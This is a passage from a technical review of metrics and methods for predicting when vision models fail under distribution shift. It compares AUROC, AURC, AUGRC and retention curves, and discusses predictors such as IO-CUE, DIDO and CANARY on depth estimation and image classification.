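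Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are failures, and recall is the share of failures that the detector flags. Unlike AUROC, this area depends on the failure rate, which makes it hard to compare between networks. Their classifiers were wrong on 5% of CIFAR-10 test images and 21% of CIFAR-100 test images. MSP had the higher AUROC on CIFAR-10 (0.93 versus 0.87) but the higher precision-recall area on CIFAR-100 (0.62 versus 0.43). A random detector's area is about equal to the error rate, so the baseline was also higher on CIFAR-100 (about 0.21 versus 0.05).

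### Wrong answers or shifted inputs

The score in the example above is *AUROC for failure*, where the positives are inputs that the base model gets wrong. *AUROC for shift* uses the same calculation, with shifted inputs as the positives and clean inputs as the negatives. A failure predictor can have a perfect AUROC for failure and a poor AUROC for shift.

Suppose the base model is wrong on a share a of clean inputs and a share b of shifted ones. A perfect right-or-wrong failure predictor scores every failure 1 and every right answer 0. If we draw one shifted input and one clean input at random:

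- the shifted input has the higher score with probability b(1 − a)
- the two scores tie with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Counting ties as half gives:

AUROC for shift = b(1 − a) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = 0.5 + (b − a)/2

If the error rate is 10% on clean inputs and 40% on shifted ones, the AUROC is 0.36 + 0.29 = 0.65. Many OOD detectors score higher, even though the failure predictor in this example never makes a mistake.

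A detector that identifies only which dataset an input came from might score every clean input 0.1 and every shifted input 0.4. Its AUROC for shift is then 1, but with equal numbers of clean and shifted inputs, its AUROC for failure is only 0.70. It gives the same score to the shifted inputs that the model gets wrong and the 60% that the model gets right, so rejecting the failures also rejects those correct predictions. A detector with a high AUROC for shift can therefore raise many false alarms when it is used to predict failure.

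However, a good failure predictor can score above 0.65. The scores of 0.1 and 0.4 are accurate average risks, and a predictor could usefully vary its scores within each dataset while keeping the two datasets' scores almost completely separate. An AUROC for shift of 0.9 could therefore come from a good forecast of risk or from a detector that responds only to novelty.

The same formula shows a problem with tests on new classes, where the model is wrong on every shifted input (b = 1). If the clean error rate is 10%, a perfect failure predictor scores only 0.95, because it correctly flags the model's errors on clean images and the test counts those images as negatives. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* recommends removing those clean errors from tests on new classes, which would raise the perfect predictor's score to 1.

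In regression, if a score predicts each input's error perfectly, its AUROC for detecting shift is the chance that a random shifted input has a larger error than a random clean one. In *Shifts*, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) trained models to predict air temperature in tropical, dry and mild climates, then tested them on snowy and polar ones. An ensemble's root-mean-square error was 1.5 degrees on the familiar climates and 2.4 degrees on the new ones. The shifted inputs were harder on average, but many familiar inputs probably still had larger errors than many shifted ones.

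### Plotting AUROC for shift against error

Researchers can also calculate AUROC for shift separately for each combination of base model and shifted dataset, then plot it against the model's measured error on that dataset. Bramlage and Curio do this for their four depth networks.

If a failure predictor responds to harm, its points should rise from left to right. A network trained on flipped rooms should make little extra error on them, so its point should be on the left, near an AUROC of 0.5. The point for a network trained without flipped rooms should be further right and higher. If all the networks have the same clean error rate, the points for a perfect right-or-wrong predictor lie on a straight line, and each extra 10 percentage points of error on shifted inputs adds 0.05 to the AUROC.

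A novelty detector that uses only the photograph gives a flipped room the same score for every network. On the flipped dataset, all the networks would therefore have the same AUROC despite their different errors, and their points would lie in a horizontal row. The detector's points can still rise from one dataset to the next, because heavy blur is usually both less familiar and more harmful than light blur. An upward trend across the whole plot is therefore weak evidence that a predictor responds to the network's errors. A rise between networks on the same dataset is much better evidence.

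This plot has other limits:

- **It has few points.** Four networks and four datasets give 16 points, and these are not independent, because each network and each dataset appears four times.
- **It doesn't show the order within a dataset.** A predictor could raise the scores of all blurred images by an amount that matches their average harm. The trend would look excellent even if the predictor had no idea which blurred images the network gets wrong.
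- **It depends on the severity of the shifts.** If all the shifts are mild, the points crowd together near 0.5. If they are all severe, the points may crowd together near 1, where AUROC can't rise any further.
- **The horizontal axis is slightly wrong.** AUROC for shift compares shifted inputs with clean ones, so it should follow the increase in error. A poor network that is wrong on 40% of both clean and blurred images belongs at 0.5, even though its error on blurred images is high.

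### Areas under risk curves

AUROC for failure ignores how often the base model is wrong. Other scores include this by imagining a system that accepts a prediction when its failure score is low and otherwise passes the input to a person. *Coverage* is the share of predictions that the system accepts, and *selective risk* is the error rate among them. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, averaged the selective risk over every possible coverage to get the area under the risk-coverage curve:

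AURC = (1/N) Σₖ (errors among the k lowest-scored inputs)/k

A lower AURC is better. In the first example, the order from lowest to highest score is right, right, wrong, right, wrong. The selective risks are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, so the AURC is their mean, 0.197. The best possible AURC for this base model is 0.13, which it would get if both wrong answers came last. *Excess AURC* is the actual AURC minus the best possible one, or 0.067 here.

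For a large test set with error rate r, Geifman and colleagues approximate the best possible AURC as r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r). A CIFAR-100 classifier that was wrong on 29% of 10,000 images had a best possible AURC of 0.048, and the approximation was off by only 0.00002. With our five inputs it would give 0.094 instead of 0.13. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) warns that the usual estimate of AURC itself may be inaccurate on small samples. (Anyone implementing excess AURC should use Geifman and colleagues' formula, since the version printed in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* doesn't give zero for a perfect order.)

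*A Call to Reflect* recommended AURC as the main score for failure detection. Three of its four authors later helped to write the main case against it. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that AURC gives too much weight to confident failures. A failure in position k counts at that step and at every later one, so it adds:

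(1/N)(1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/N)

With 1,000 inputs ranked by confidence, a failure on the most confident input adds about 11 times as much to AURC as a failure in the middle of the ranking. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives the general form of AURC as −E[ln(1 − G) · loss], where G is the share of inputs with lower confidence. The weight on an input's loss therefore grows without limit as G approaches 1.

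On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found that one method had higher accuracy and a higher AUROC for failure than another, but a worse AURC. They traced the worse AURC to a few very confident mistakes out of 446. The images in those few cases were ambiguous or had the wrong label, so label noise may have decided which method had the better AURC.

They propose dividing the number of accepted errors by the whole test set instead of by the accepted part. The area under this *generalised risk* curve, AUGRC, is the chance that a random input is both accepted and wrong, averaged over all coverages. For right-or-wrong errors it depends only on accuracy and AUROC for failure:

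AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

Our five inputs have an accuracy of 0.6 and an AUROC of 5/6, so their AUGRC is 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12. Under AUGRC, a failure in first place counts only twice as much as one in the middle. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 methods on six datasets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the datasets.

The choice matters less when all the failure predictors are for the same frozen base model. Accuracy is then the same for all of them, so the formula ranks them in the same order as AUROC for failure. AURC can still rank them differently. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* notes that a higher AUROC doesn't guarantee a better accuracy-coverage area, which is AURC measured with accuracy instead of error.

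AURC's heavy weight on confident failures can be useful when a system accepts only the safest tenth of its predictions, because those failures are the ones that matter. But selective risk at 10% coverage tests such a system more directly than any area under a curve. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) points out that a method can do best at 50–70% coverage and worse at 80%, and still have a good overall area.

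### When errors have a size

All these scores for classifiers depend on labelling each answer right or wrong, so AUROC for failure doesn't exist for depth estimates until someone chooses a tolerance. Suppose two failure predictors give these forecasts for four photographs, in metres:

| Photograph | Actual error | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
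| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

If we tolerate errors up to 0.5 metres, only photograph 4 is a failure, and predictor A has an AUROC of 1. With a tolerance of 0.25 metres, photographs 3 and 4 are both failures, and A's AUROC falls to 0.75. At 0.15 metres, the AUROC is 1 again. AUROC for shift needs no tolerance, because its labels depend only on which dataset an image came from. This is convenient for regression, but the score never uses the actual errors.

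Spearman's rank correlation avoids the tolerance and does use the actual errors. If dᵢ is the difference between an input's position in the order of forecasts and its position in the order of actual errors, then without ties:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Predictors A and B each swap one pair of neighbours, so both have a rank correlation of 0.8, although B's mistake is larger. A swaps errors of 0.2 and 0.3 metres, while B ranks an error of 1.0 metre below one of 0.3. Rank correlation can also mislead when researchers pool clean and shifted images. If the shifted images have larger errors and higher forecasts, the correlation can be high even when the order within each group is random.

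An *error-retention curve* takes the size of the errors into account. Malinin and colleagues replace the predictions with the highest uncertainty by the correct answers, as if a person had supplied them, and track the average error that remains. With the inputs in order of predicted error, the area under the curve is:

R-AUC = (1/N²) Σₖ (total actual error of the k lowest-scored inputs)

This comes to 0.163 metres for a perfect order, 0.169 for A and 0.206 for B, so B's worse mistake now adds more to the area. Traub and colleagues note that this is the same kind of curve as their generalised risk, but uses the size of the error instead of whether the prediction is right or wrong. The area falls if either the base model or the failure predictor improves, so a lower area doesn't show which one improved. A few huge errors can also dominate it.

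Malinin and colleagues also use an F1-retention curve, which again depends on the tolerance. It treats the inputs with the lowest uncertainty as acceptable and scores that choice by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Traub and colleagues show that the area under this curve can fall as the base model improves. Even when uncertainty ranks the inputs perfectly, the area is about 0.71 for a model whose predictions are acceptable 56% of the time and 0.61 for one whose predictions always are.

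### Base models of different accuracy

Scores are hard to compare between base models because the positives in AUROC for failure are each model's own mistakes. Suppose one network makes ten errors and its failure predictor has an AUROC of 0.7. A worse network makes the same ten errors plus ten obvious ones, which the predictor ranks above every right answer. If the first ten rank as well as before, the AUROC rises to 0.85, although the network is wrong twice as often.

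*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* compares ConfidNet, which predicts the true class's probability, with Monte Carlo dropout, which averages many runs of a network with random units switched off. ConfidNet had the better AUROC for failure on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But dropout's averaging also made the classifier more accurate, and dropout had the better AURC on both datasets, narrowly on CIFAR-10 (0.00523 versus 0.00532) and more clearly on CIFAR-100 (0.067 versus 0.073). Dropout also had the better AUGRC on both when Traub and colleagues rescored the benchmark.

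AURC and AUGRC deliberately reward accuracy, so they can't isolate the quality of the failure predictor either. The formulas above give these values for two base models, one wrong on 5% of inputs and one on 30%:

| Score | Perfect order, 5% errors | Random order, 5% errors | Perfect order, 30% errors | Random order, 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for failure | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AURC | 0.001 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.300 |
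| Excess AURC | 0 | 0.049 | 0 | 0.250 |
| AUGRC | 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.045 | 0.150 |

A perfect failure predictor for the weaker model has the same AURC as random guessing for the stronger one. Excess AURC is meant to remove this effect. Shin and Kim use it as their main score because they consider it comparable between networks of different accuracy. Traub and colleagues dispute that, and the table supports their objection, since two equally useless random orders have excess AURCs of 0.049 and 0.250. This doesn't undermine Shin and Kim's main result, because they compare MSP with and without their distance score on the same network and data.

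The fairest comparison of failure predictors uses the same base model and the same inputs for each. Tests of transfer between networks can't do this, because they change the base model on purpose. Reporting each base model's accuracy beside the AUROC for predicting its failures at least lets readers see whether differences in AUROC coincide with differences in accuracy.

### From a score to a decision

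A deployed system also needs a threshold. For a fixed threshold, a common score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures that the system flags and the share of right answers that it accepts:

Balanced accuracy = ½(failures flagged/all failures + right answers accepted/all right answers)

In the first example, a threshold of 0.33 catches both failures but flags one right answer, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.83. A threshold of 0.5 misses one failure and flags no right answers, which gives 0.75. If a detector only outputs yes or no, its balanced accuracy equals its AUROC. Our perfect failure predictor flags 40% of shifted inputs and accepts 90% of clean ones, so its balanced accuracy as a shift detector is 0.65, the same as its AUROC. Like AUROC, balanced accuracy doesn't show how many alarms will be false when failures are rare.

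Li and colleagues use two thresholds, one for correctness and one for novelty, and extend AURC by taking the smallest area that any combination of the two can achieve. This score is never worse than ordinary AURC, because a system can always leave the novelty threshold unused. A small improvement is therefore weak evidence that the novelty score will help on new data.

Failures also differ in how much harm they do. *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models, proves that two systems can have the same AURC and excess AURC while one makes more harmful mistakes. The system with the better AURC can also be less useful. This applies to any score that uses only the order of right and wrong answers, including AUROC for failure.

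Choosing a threshold requires labelled data. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared scores for a CIFAR-10 classifier, allowing a threshold only if a statistical upper bound on the error rate of the accepted predictions was at most 5%. With 1,000 held-out images, a score based on the entropy of the class probabilities (AUROC 0.923) accepted 84.8% of test images, of which 2.05% were wrong. A combination that added a feature distance (AUROC 0.881) accepted 80.6%, of which 2.21% were wrong. With only 250 held-out images, no threshold for the combination met the requirement. This was one network on clean images, but it shows how a difference in AUROC can affect the number of predictions a system can safely accept. The bound assumes that future images come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, so it no longer holds if the images become blurred or noisy.

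## Does a failure predictor trained on clean data catch corruptions it has never seen?

A failure predictor can stay accurate on new data without retraining if the new data contain the same kinds of input in different proportions. For a depth network f, the expected squared error on an input x is:

e(x) = E[(f(x) − y)² | x]

The value of e(x) depends on the frozen network and on the correct answers for x, but not on how often x occurs. A predictor that has learned e(x) therefore remains correct after a *covariate shift*, which changes how often each input occurs but not its correct answers.

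Suppose 90% of the photographs in the probe set show well-lit rooms, where the expected squared error is 0.04, and 10% show dim rooms, where it is 0.36. The average error is 0.072. In a new building where half the rooms are dim, the average error and the average forecast both rise to 0.20, although the predictor hasn't changed.

A real predictor g only approximates e(x). If p(x) and q(x) are the densities of x in the clean and the new data, then:

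E_q[(g − e)²] = E_p[(q/p)(g − e)²] ≤ W · E_p[(g − e)²]

Here W is the largest value of q(x)/p(x). In the example, dim rooms are five times as common as before, so the predictor's mean squared error can grow at most fivefold.

The bound is useless if the new data include inputs that never occur in the clean data, because p(x) is zero for those inputs and W is infinite. Most corrupted photographs are probably such inputs. The predictor has to extrapolate to them, and its accuracy on clean photographs doesn't limit how wrong it can be on corrupted ones.

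Severe corruption can also change which answers are correct for a given input. Suppose every nearly white photograph in the clean data shows a blank wall two metres away, which the network handles well. After heavy brightening, photographs of many different rooms also look nearly white. The predictor still predicts a small error for them, but their correct depth maps vary widely.

### What the theory proves

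Bramlage and Curio give a theoretical reason to hope that forecasts rise on unfamiliar inputs. Let S be the set of familiar inputs and M = f(S) the set of depth maps that the base model produces for them. Their Proposition 1 states that two functions exist:

g_a(x) = σ(x)

g_e(f(x)) = λ · d(f(x), M), with λ > 0

Here σ(x) is the noise level and d measures how far a depth map is from M. A corollary is that training on diverse enough familiar and unfamiliar data gives a predictor close to g_a + g_e, with λ = 1 in the region the training data cover.

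Existence is easy to prove because we can define a distance to any set M. But clean data can't determine λ, since every depth map in a clean probe set is at distance zero from M. The corollary therefore doesn't apply to a predictor trained only on clean photographs.

Distance from M is also an imperfect guide to error. A blurred photograph of a cluttered room might give a depth map that would be normal for a tidy room. The map is wrong, but its distance from M is zero. A correct depth map of a street is far from M because it includes distances that no room has. IO-CUE's loss is lowest when the forecast equals the expected squared error, so the corollary's formula can hold only where the distance happens to match the network's squared bias.

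A more general objection is that a network can't learn epistemic uncertainty by minimising a loss on finite data. Bramlage and Curio cite Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), among others, for this argument. It was made against methods that train one network to output both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but it also applies to failure predictors, because the loss depends only on forecasts for inputs in the training data. Two predictors with the same loss can therefore disagree completely about all other inputs.

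Bramlage and Curio make a weaker claim for IO-CUE. They aim for a relative signal, meaning a score that is higher on inputs the base model has learned less about, even if the score's size is wrong. That would be enough for OOD detection, but whether training on clean data produces such a signal has to be tested.

### Unfamiliar rooms and street scenes

Bramlage and Curio first trained IO-CUE on unaltered NYU photographs and tested it on flipped ones. Flipping doesn't change the brightness, colours or amount of edges, so a predictor can't detect it from such simple properties. IO-CUE detected the flipped photographs with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for BayesCap and 0.97 for the five-network ensemble. Both failure predictors underestimated the error. The two predictors did slightly better on the ApolloScape street scenes, but still much worse than the ensemble.

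The researchers then added random blur and colour changes to the probe set, but no flips. Both predictors improved markedly on flipped rooms and on street scenes. The researchers suggest that the altered photographs make the base model fail in more ways, so the predictor learns more of the signs of failure in the base model's depth maps. This fits the theory, because altered photographs can push the depth maps away from M and give the predictor some evidence about λ. The predictor may also have learned a cruder rule, such as predicting more error whenever an image looks odd. A higher AUROC for shift is consistent with either explanation.

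In a separate experiment, they flipped half the probe images and tested predictors of different sizes, each trained for 10,000 steps, on the street scenes. Flipping raised the AUROC from about 0.5 (chance) to 0.9 for the smallest predictor and from about 0.6 to 0.99 for the largest. A flipped living room looks nothing like a road, so the predictor must have learned something more general than how to recognise flips.

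The figure of 0.6 is surprisingly low, because in the main experiment the same large predictor trained on unaltered photographs for 30,000 steps and scored slightly higher than the 0.79 it got on flipped rooms. The difference in training length may explain the gap. If so, how well a predictor extrapolates from clean data depends on details that may not be visible in its score on clean test data.

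Bramlage and Curio also tested IO-CUE on images with Gaussian noise added to every pixel. They used seven noise levels, with standard deviations from 0.01 to 0.5 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The average forecast and the base model's error both rose with the noise level.

They then gave the predictor the noisy photograph together with the depth map the base model had produced from the clean one. The forecasts rose almost as much. Bramlage and Curio take this as evidence that IO-CUE responds to noise in the data, not only to the base model's output. That seems right, but the depth map was exactly as accurate as before, so the higher forecast was a false alarm. This suggests that much of IO-CUE's response to noise comes from how the photograph looks. In normal use, noisy photographs do produce worse depth maps, but that would no longer hold for a base model trained to handle noise.

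### Corrupted driving scenes

The tests above measure whether error forecasts rise on shifted images. A failure predictor should still rank the errors within those images. Yu, Franchi and colleagues (2023), in *Discretization-Induced Dirichlet Posterior for Robust Uncertainty Quantification on Regression*, tested this on KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes with depths measured by lidar, a laser scanner. They trained failure predictors for a frozen depth network on clean images, then applied 18 corruptions, including noise, blur, fog, snow and darkness, to the test images at five levels of severity.

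Their score is similar to an error-retention curve. It removes the pixels with the highest predicted error, 5% at a time, and tracks the error of the remaining pixels. They report the area between this curve and the one for a perfect order, and the area between this curve and the one for a random order. Adding the two gives the largest possible gain over random removal, so we can calculate the share of that gain that each predictor achieved:

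| Severity | Base model's error (metres) | Laplace loss | Gaussian loss | Generalised Gaussian loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 90% | 90% | 88% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 88% | 88% | 82% |
| 3 | 4.9 | 82% | 82% | 71% |
| 5 | 8.3 | 72% | 67% | 38% |

The predictors still ranked pixels usefully when the base model's root-mean-square error had more than tripled. The choice of loss mattered little on clean images but a lot under heavy corruption. The generalised Gaussian loss, which BayesCap also uses, did worst. The Laplace loss, log(2b) + |f(x) − y|/b, where b is the forecast, held up best. This may be because it is lowest when b equals the average absolute error, so a few huge errors affect b less than they affect a variance forecast.

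Part of this success could come from ranking pixels by distance alone, because distant points tend to have larger errors in metres whether or not the image is foggy. Yu and colleagues also measured error as a fraction of the true distance, which reduces this effect. By that measure, the Laplace predictor's share fell from about 64% on clean images to 53% at the highest severity.

Predictors that ranked pixels well within corrupted images were not necessarily good at detecting unfamiliar images. When Yu and colleagues gave the driving network indoor photographs from NYU, the predictor with the Laplace loss distinguished indoor pixels from outdoor ones with an AUROC of only 0.65. The Gaussian loss reached 0.75, and the generalised Gaussian, which had been worst at ranking corrupted pixels, did best at 0.81. An ensemble scored 0.62.

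Yu and colleagues' own method, DIDO, did much better, with an AUROC of 0.98. It ignores the exact size of the errors. For each training image, it sorts the pixels by error and divides them into K equal groups, with K = 32 in the depth experiments. A network then outputs an amount of evidence eₖ ≥ 0 for each group, and the uncertainty is:

u = K / Σₖ (eₖ + 1)

With no evidence, u = 32/32 = 1, and with 288 units of evidence in total, u = 32/320 = 0.1. The loss falls when the network assigns evidence to the correct group, but a second term penalises evidence in general. The network should therefore output a lot of evidence only for patterns that are common in the training data. Training on clean data doesn't force the evidence to be low on indoor photographs, so DIDO also relies on extrapolation, which worked in this test.

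An AUROC of 0.98 may be too high for a pure failure predictor. Errors on distant buildings can be larger in metres than errors in a small room, and a perfect forecast of error size would then rank some outdoor pixels above indoor ones. DIDO's groups also ranked pixel errors less well than the Laplace predictor's forecasts, with about 52% of the possible gain at the highest severity, compared with 72% for the Laplace predictor. Yu and colleagues therefore use two outputs, one for the size of the error and one for unfamiliarity.

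Yu and colleagues' experiment on estimating age from photographs of faces shows that neither DIDO nor the ordinary error predictor is always better at detecting unfamiliar images. Both distinguished faces from house numbers, handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 images with AUROCs of 0.96 or more. On photographs of cats and dogs, however, DIDO scored 0.56 and the ordinary error predictor 0.83. Yu and colleagues suggest that DIDO's network outputs too much evidence for pets because they have features similar to human faces.

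### Classifiers and the softmax baseline

A classifier already provides a confidence score, its maximum softmax probability (MSP), so training a failure predictor is worthwhile only if it improves on MSP. In FD-Shifts, the benchmark from *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, even ConfidNet did not consistently outperform MSP.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores using the same protocol. One was a learned confidence score, from ConfidNet or one of two other training methods. They tested whether each score could find a classifier's mistakes on ordinary test images and detect images from other datasets, such as textures and house numbers. They grouped these datasets by similarity to the training data.

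For a small convolutional network, learned confidence and MSP were among the best scores at finding ordinary mistakes. On datasets similar to the training data, scores computed from the raw logits mostly did best. On less similar datasets, the best scores measured how an input's features lie relative to the class averages or the boundaries between classes. A likely reason learned confidence did less well on these datasets is that it is trained on confusions between known classes, and an image of an unknown class need not resemble any of them.

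The comparison was fair to a failure predictor because it set unfamiliar images only against correctly classified familiar ones, so a perfect failure predictor could have scored 1. However, all the shifts introduced new classes, which makes them a poor guide to blur or noise. The evidence for including a score among the best is also stronger than the evidence for excluding one, because with a stricter correction for multiple comparisons, every winning group kept its members but some could gain new ones.

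Such rankings also depend on the base model. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 OOD detectors on 56 ResNet50 networks trained with different recipes. No detector was best for all of them. OOD detection improved with network accuracy up to the accuracy of the standard network, then got slightly worse. A result from a single base model, like IO-CUE's on flipped rooms, may therefore not hold for another.

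On corruptions, MSP itself holds up well. Shin and Kim measured its AUROC for failure on ImageNet images with 15 corruptions at five severities. They also used two collections of natural shifts: ImageNet-A, which contains unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard, and ImageNet-R, which contains artistic and other renditions. On clean images, MSP scored 0.878 for a vision transformer and 0.876 for a ResNet50. The shifted results below include CANARY, their combination of MSP with a distance score:

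| Images | Transformer, MSP | Transformer, CANARY | ResNet50, MSP | ResNet50, CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.8575 | 0.8577 | 0.8515 | 0.8518 |
| Blur | 0.8531 | 0.8536 | 0.8281 | 0.8296 |
| Weather | 0.8598 | 0.8606 | 0.8493 | 0.8508 |
| Digital | 0.8551 | 0.8565 | 0.8448 | 0.8458 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.6842 | 0.6865 | 0.5538 | 0.5562 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.8272 | 0.8289 | 0.8244 | 0.8306 |

MSP ranked errors only slightly worse on corrupted images than on clean ones. It did much worse on ImageNet-A, where the images are undamaged but the classifier makes confident mistakes. So synthetic corruption is a fairly easy test of failure prediction for classifiers, and a score that does well on it may not work on difficult natural images.

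### How CANARY adds to MSP

CANARY doesn't train a network to predict errors. It uses the base model's errors only to choose reference images and tune one number, all on clean data. We can think of it as a very small failure predictor, with little opportunity to learn a rule that breaks under shift. It works in four steps:

1. **Remove the main directions.** Shin and Kim take the features φ(x) of the training images that the classifier gets right. They find the 512 directions in which these features vary most and remove them. What remains is the residual r(x) = (I − VVᵀ)(φ(x) − μ), where the columns of V are the removed directions and μ is the average feature vector.
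2. **Measure a distance.** If the classifier predicts "cat", the score is the distance from r(x) to its 100th nearest neighbour among the residuals of correctly classified training cats.
3. **Convert to percentiles.** The distance becomes s_r, the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance. MSP becomes s_m in the same way, so that a low value of either means the input is unusual.
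4. **Combine them.** The final confidence is w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r, with the weight w tuned on the clean validation images.

The weight w determines how much an unusual residual can change the ranking. Suppose an image has s_m = 0.6 and s_r falls from 0.5 to 0.01. With w = 0.95, as for the transformer above, this lowers the final score as much as a drop in s_m from 0.60 to 0.49 would. With w = 0.70, as for the network EfficientNet-B4, the effect equals a drop in s_m from 0.60 to 0.11.

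The distance improves on MSP only if it detects errors that MSP misses, so a distance that works well alone may add nothing to MSP. When Shin and Kim used the residual distance alone, comparing an image with its predicted class instead of with all training images raised the AUROC by 5.6 percentage points. When they added MSP, which already reflects most of this information, the difference shrank to about 0.2 points. Comparing with the predicted class still helped on ImageNet-A, where comparing with all training images made the transformer's combined score worse than MSP alone.

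This also explains why CANARY helps most when MSP is weak. If MSP already ranks errors well, the distance can help identify few additional mistakes, and tuning gives MSP nearly all the weight. CANARY raised the average AUROC under shift from 0.8537 to 0.8545 for the transformer, and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 for EfficientNet-B4, where MSP was weaker even on clean images.

These networks have different architectures, so Shin and Kim also compared two versions of the same transformer with different fine-tuning. In the version where MSP's AUROC on clean images was 0.878, CANARY's average gain under shift was 0.08 points. In the version where it was 0.865, the gain was 0.42 points. MSP's score on clean data can therefore give a rough idea of how much CANARY will help. Shin and Kim observed this pattern across nine networks but don't derive it mathematically.

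The explanation for the first step is less certain. Changing the number of removed directions, even to zero, moved the combined AUROC by at most 0.0021. Shin and Kim think the removed directions only repeat what MSP already measures, so removing them makes little difference to the combination. That may be right, but it means removing them isn't why CANARY works.

CANARY matched or beat MSP in 382 of 385 settings, but 375 of the 385 are synthetic corruptions, where the gains in the table above are often 0.001 or less. The result is mainly evidence that CANARY rarely does much worse than MSP. In the worst setting, its AUROC was only 0.0002 below MSP's. The worst drops for three other scores were 0.04, 0.13 and 0.44, so a score that does well on average can fail badly on a particular network or shift.

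CANARY also can't detect a mistake when the image's features are typical of the wrong class, as with the dog that has a cat's features. Shin and Kim suggest adding information from outside the features, such as the raw input.

### New kinds of image

Besides blurred images of familiar scenes, a predictor may be given images of entirely different things. Kirchhof and colleagues trained a loss predictor on everyday photographs from ImageNet-21k and tested it on twelve new datasets. It generally did better on datasets that were more similar to its training data. Its AUROC was 0.74 on pets, 0.63 on bird species, 0.59 on car models and 0.495 on house numbers, which is no better than chance.

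Most of this transfer may come from the base model rather than the loss predictor. Kirchhof and colleagues also scored each image by the entropy of the original classifier's probabilities over its 21,000 classes, even for datasets with other classes. This entropy ranks errors about as well as the loss predictor does, with an average AUROC of 0.648 over the twelve datasets, compared with 0.652. The loss predictor still has a practical advantage because it is far smaller than the layer that computes those probabilities.

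Blur, grey boxes and noise all raised the predictor's scores, although it had not been trained on any of them. Its AUROC for distinguishing new datasets from the training data was 0.503, which is about chance. Kirchhof and colleagues wanted the predictor to ignore this difference, because one that gave every new dataset high scores would be useless for comparing images within a dataset.

Kirchhof and colleagues also strongly altered half of the training images. Unlike in Bramlage and Curio's experiments, this didn't help, and some alterations made the predictor worse. The two results are compatible because Bramlage and Curio tested whether shifted images got higher scores than clean ones, while Kirchhof and colleagues tested whether the predictor ranked errors within ordinary datasets of birds, cars and products. Kirchhof and colleagues suspect that artificial damage doesn't resemble the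 ambiguity found in real photographs.

*On the Generalization of Representation Uncertainty in Earth Observation* reports that loss predictors trained on ImageNet did worse than random scores on most measures when applied to satellite and aerial images. The features transferred well, since images with similar features tended to share labels about as often with the ImageNet networks as with networks trained on satellite images. The problem was therefore in the loss predictor, which had learned which everyday photographs are hard to classify.

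Predictors trained on satellite or aerial images transferred much better. Training on aerial photographs of France gave the best scores for identifying tree species in Chile and New Zealand. Predictors trained only on images of land also worked for detecting debris at sea.

Resolution mattered more than geography. Each pixel covers 20 centimetres of ground in the French photographs and 50 centimetres in the Chilean and New Zealand ones, but 10 metres in the other main training set, which is from Europe. To test the effect of resolution, the researchers trained predictors on the European images at several resolutions, then gradually reduced the resolution of the French test images, which is itself a kind of corruption. Predictors trained on sharper images did better at first, but those trained on coarser images overtook them once the test images were more than eight times coarser.

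The researchers also checked whether the scores could forecast the losses of models trained separately for each task. In most cases, removing the images with the highest scores lowered the average loss on the rest. The French photographs were an exception when the loss was averaged over all pixels, but the scores worked almost perfectly when the researchers used the loss of the worst pixel instead. A single score for a whole image can therefore predict whether it contains a serious error but not how much of it is wrong. The predictors built by Bramlage and Curio and by Yu and colleagues avoid this problem by making a separate forecast for each pixel.

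Finally, the study tested real corruption, using European satellite images excluded from the main dataset because of cloud, cloud shadow or snow. The predictor trained on French aerial photographs gave these images higher scores than clear ones for all four sizes of base model, while the one trained on ImageNet did not. The first result is encouraging because the corruption wasn't artificial, but comparing cloudy images with clear ones doesn't show whether the predictor can distinguish the cloudy images the base model gets wrong from those it gets right.

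## Can an estimator fitted to one network flag the failures of networks trained differently?

When a developer retrains a depth network, the old failure predictor is useful only if it has learned signs of error that the new network shares. Two networks with the same architecture can store the same information in different units, so weights fitted to one network's inner features usually don't work on another's. A developer would therefore have to refit ConfidNet, or the linear heads of Jordahn and colleagues, for each new network. IO-CUE takes only the photograph and the depth map, and every network of this kind outputs a distance for each pixel, so it can run on another depth network unchanged. Bramlage and Curio tested whether its error predictions are still informative on other networks.

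### Four networks and four altered datasets

Four new depth networks were trained on NYU Depth v2, each with a different random alteration to the training photographs. Every network was then tested on every alteration, giving 16 combinations.

| Alteration | During training | During testing |
|---|---|---|
| Flip | Half the photographs | Every photograph |
| Colour jitter | Small random changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue (strength 0.1) | Every photograph |
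| Gaussian blur | Widths up to σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.0 for every photograph |
| Greyscale | Half the photographs | Every photograph |

The failure predictor was the IO-CUE model from the earlier experiments, used without retraining. It had been trained only on unaltered photographs and the original network's depth maps, so its training data included neither the alterations nor any depth maps from the four networks.

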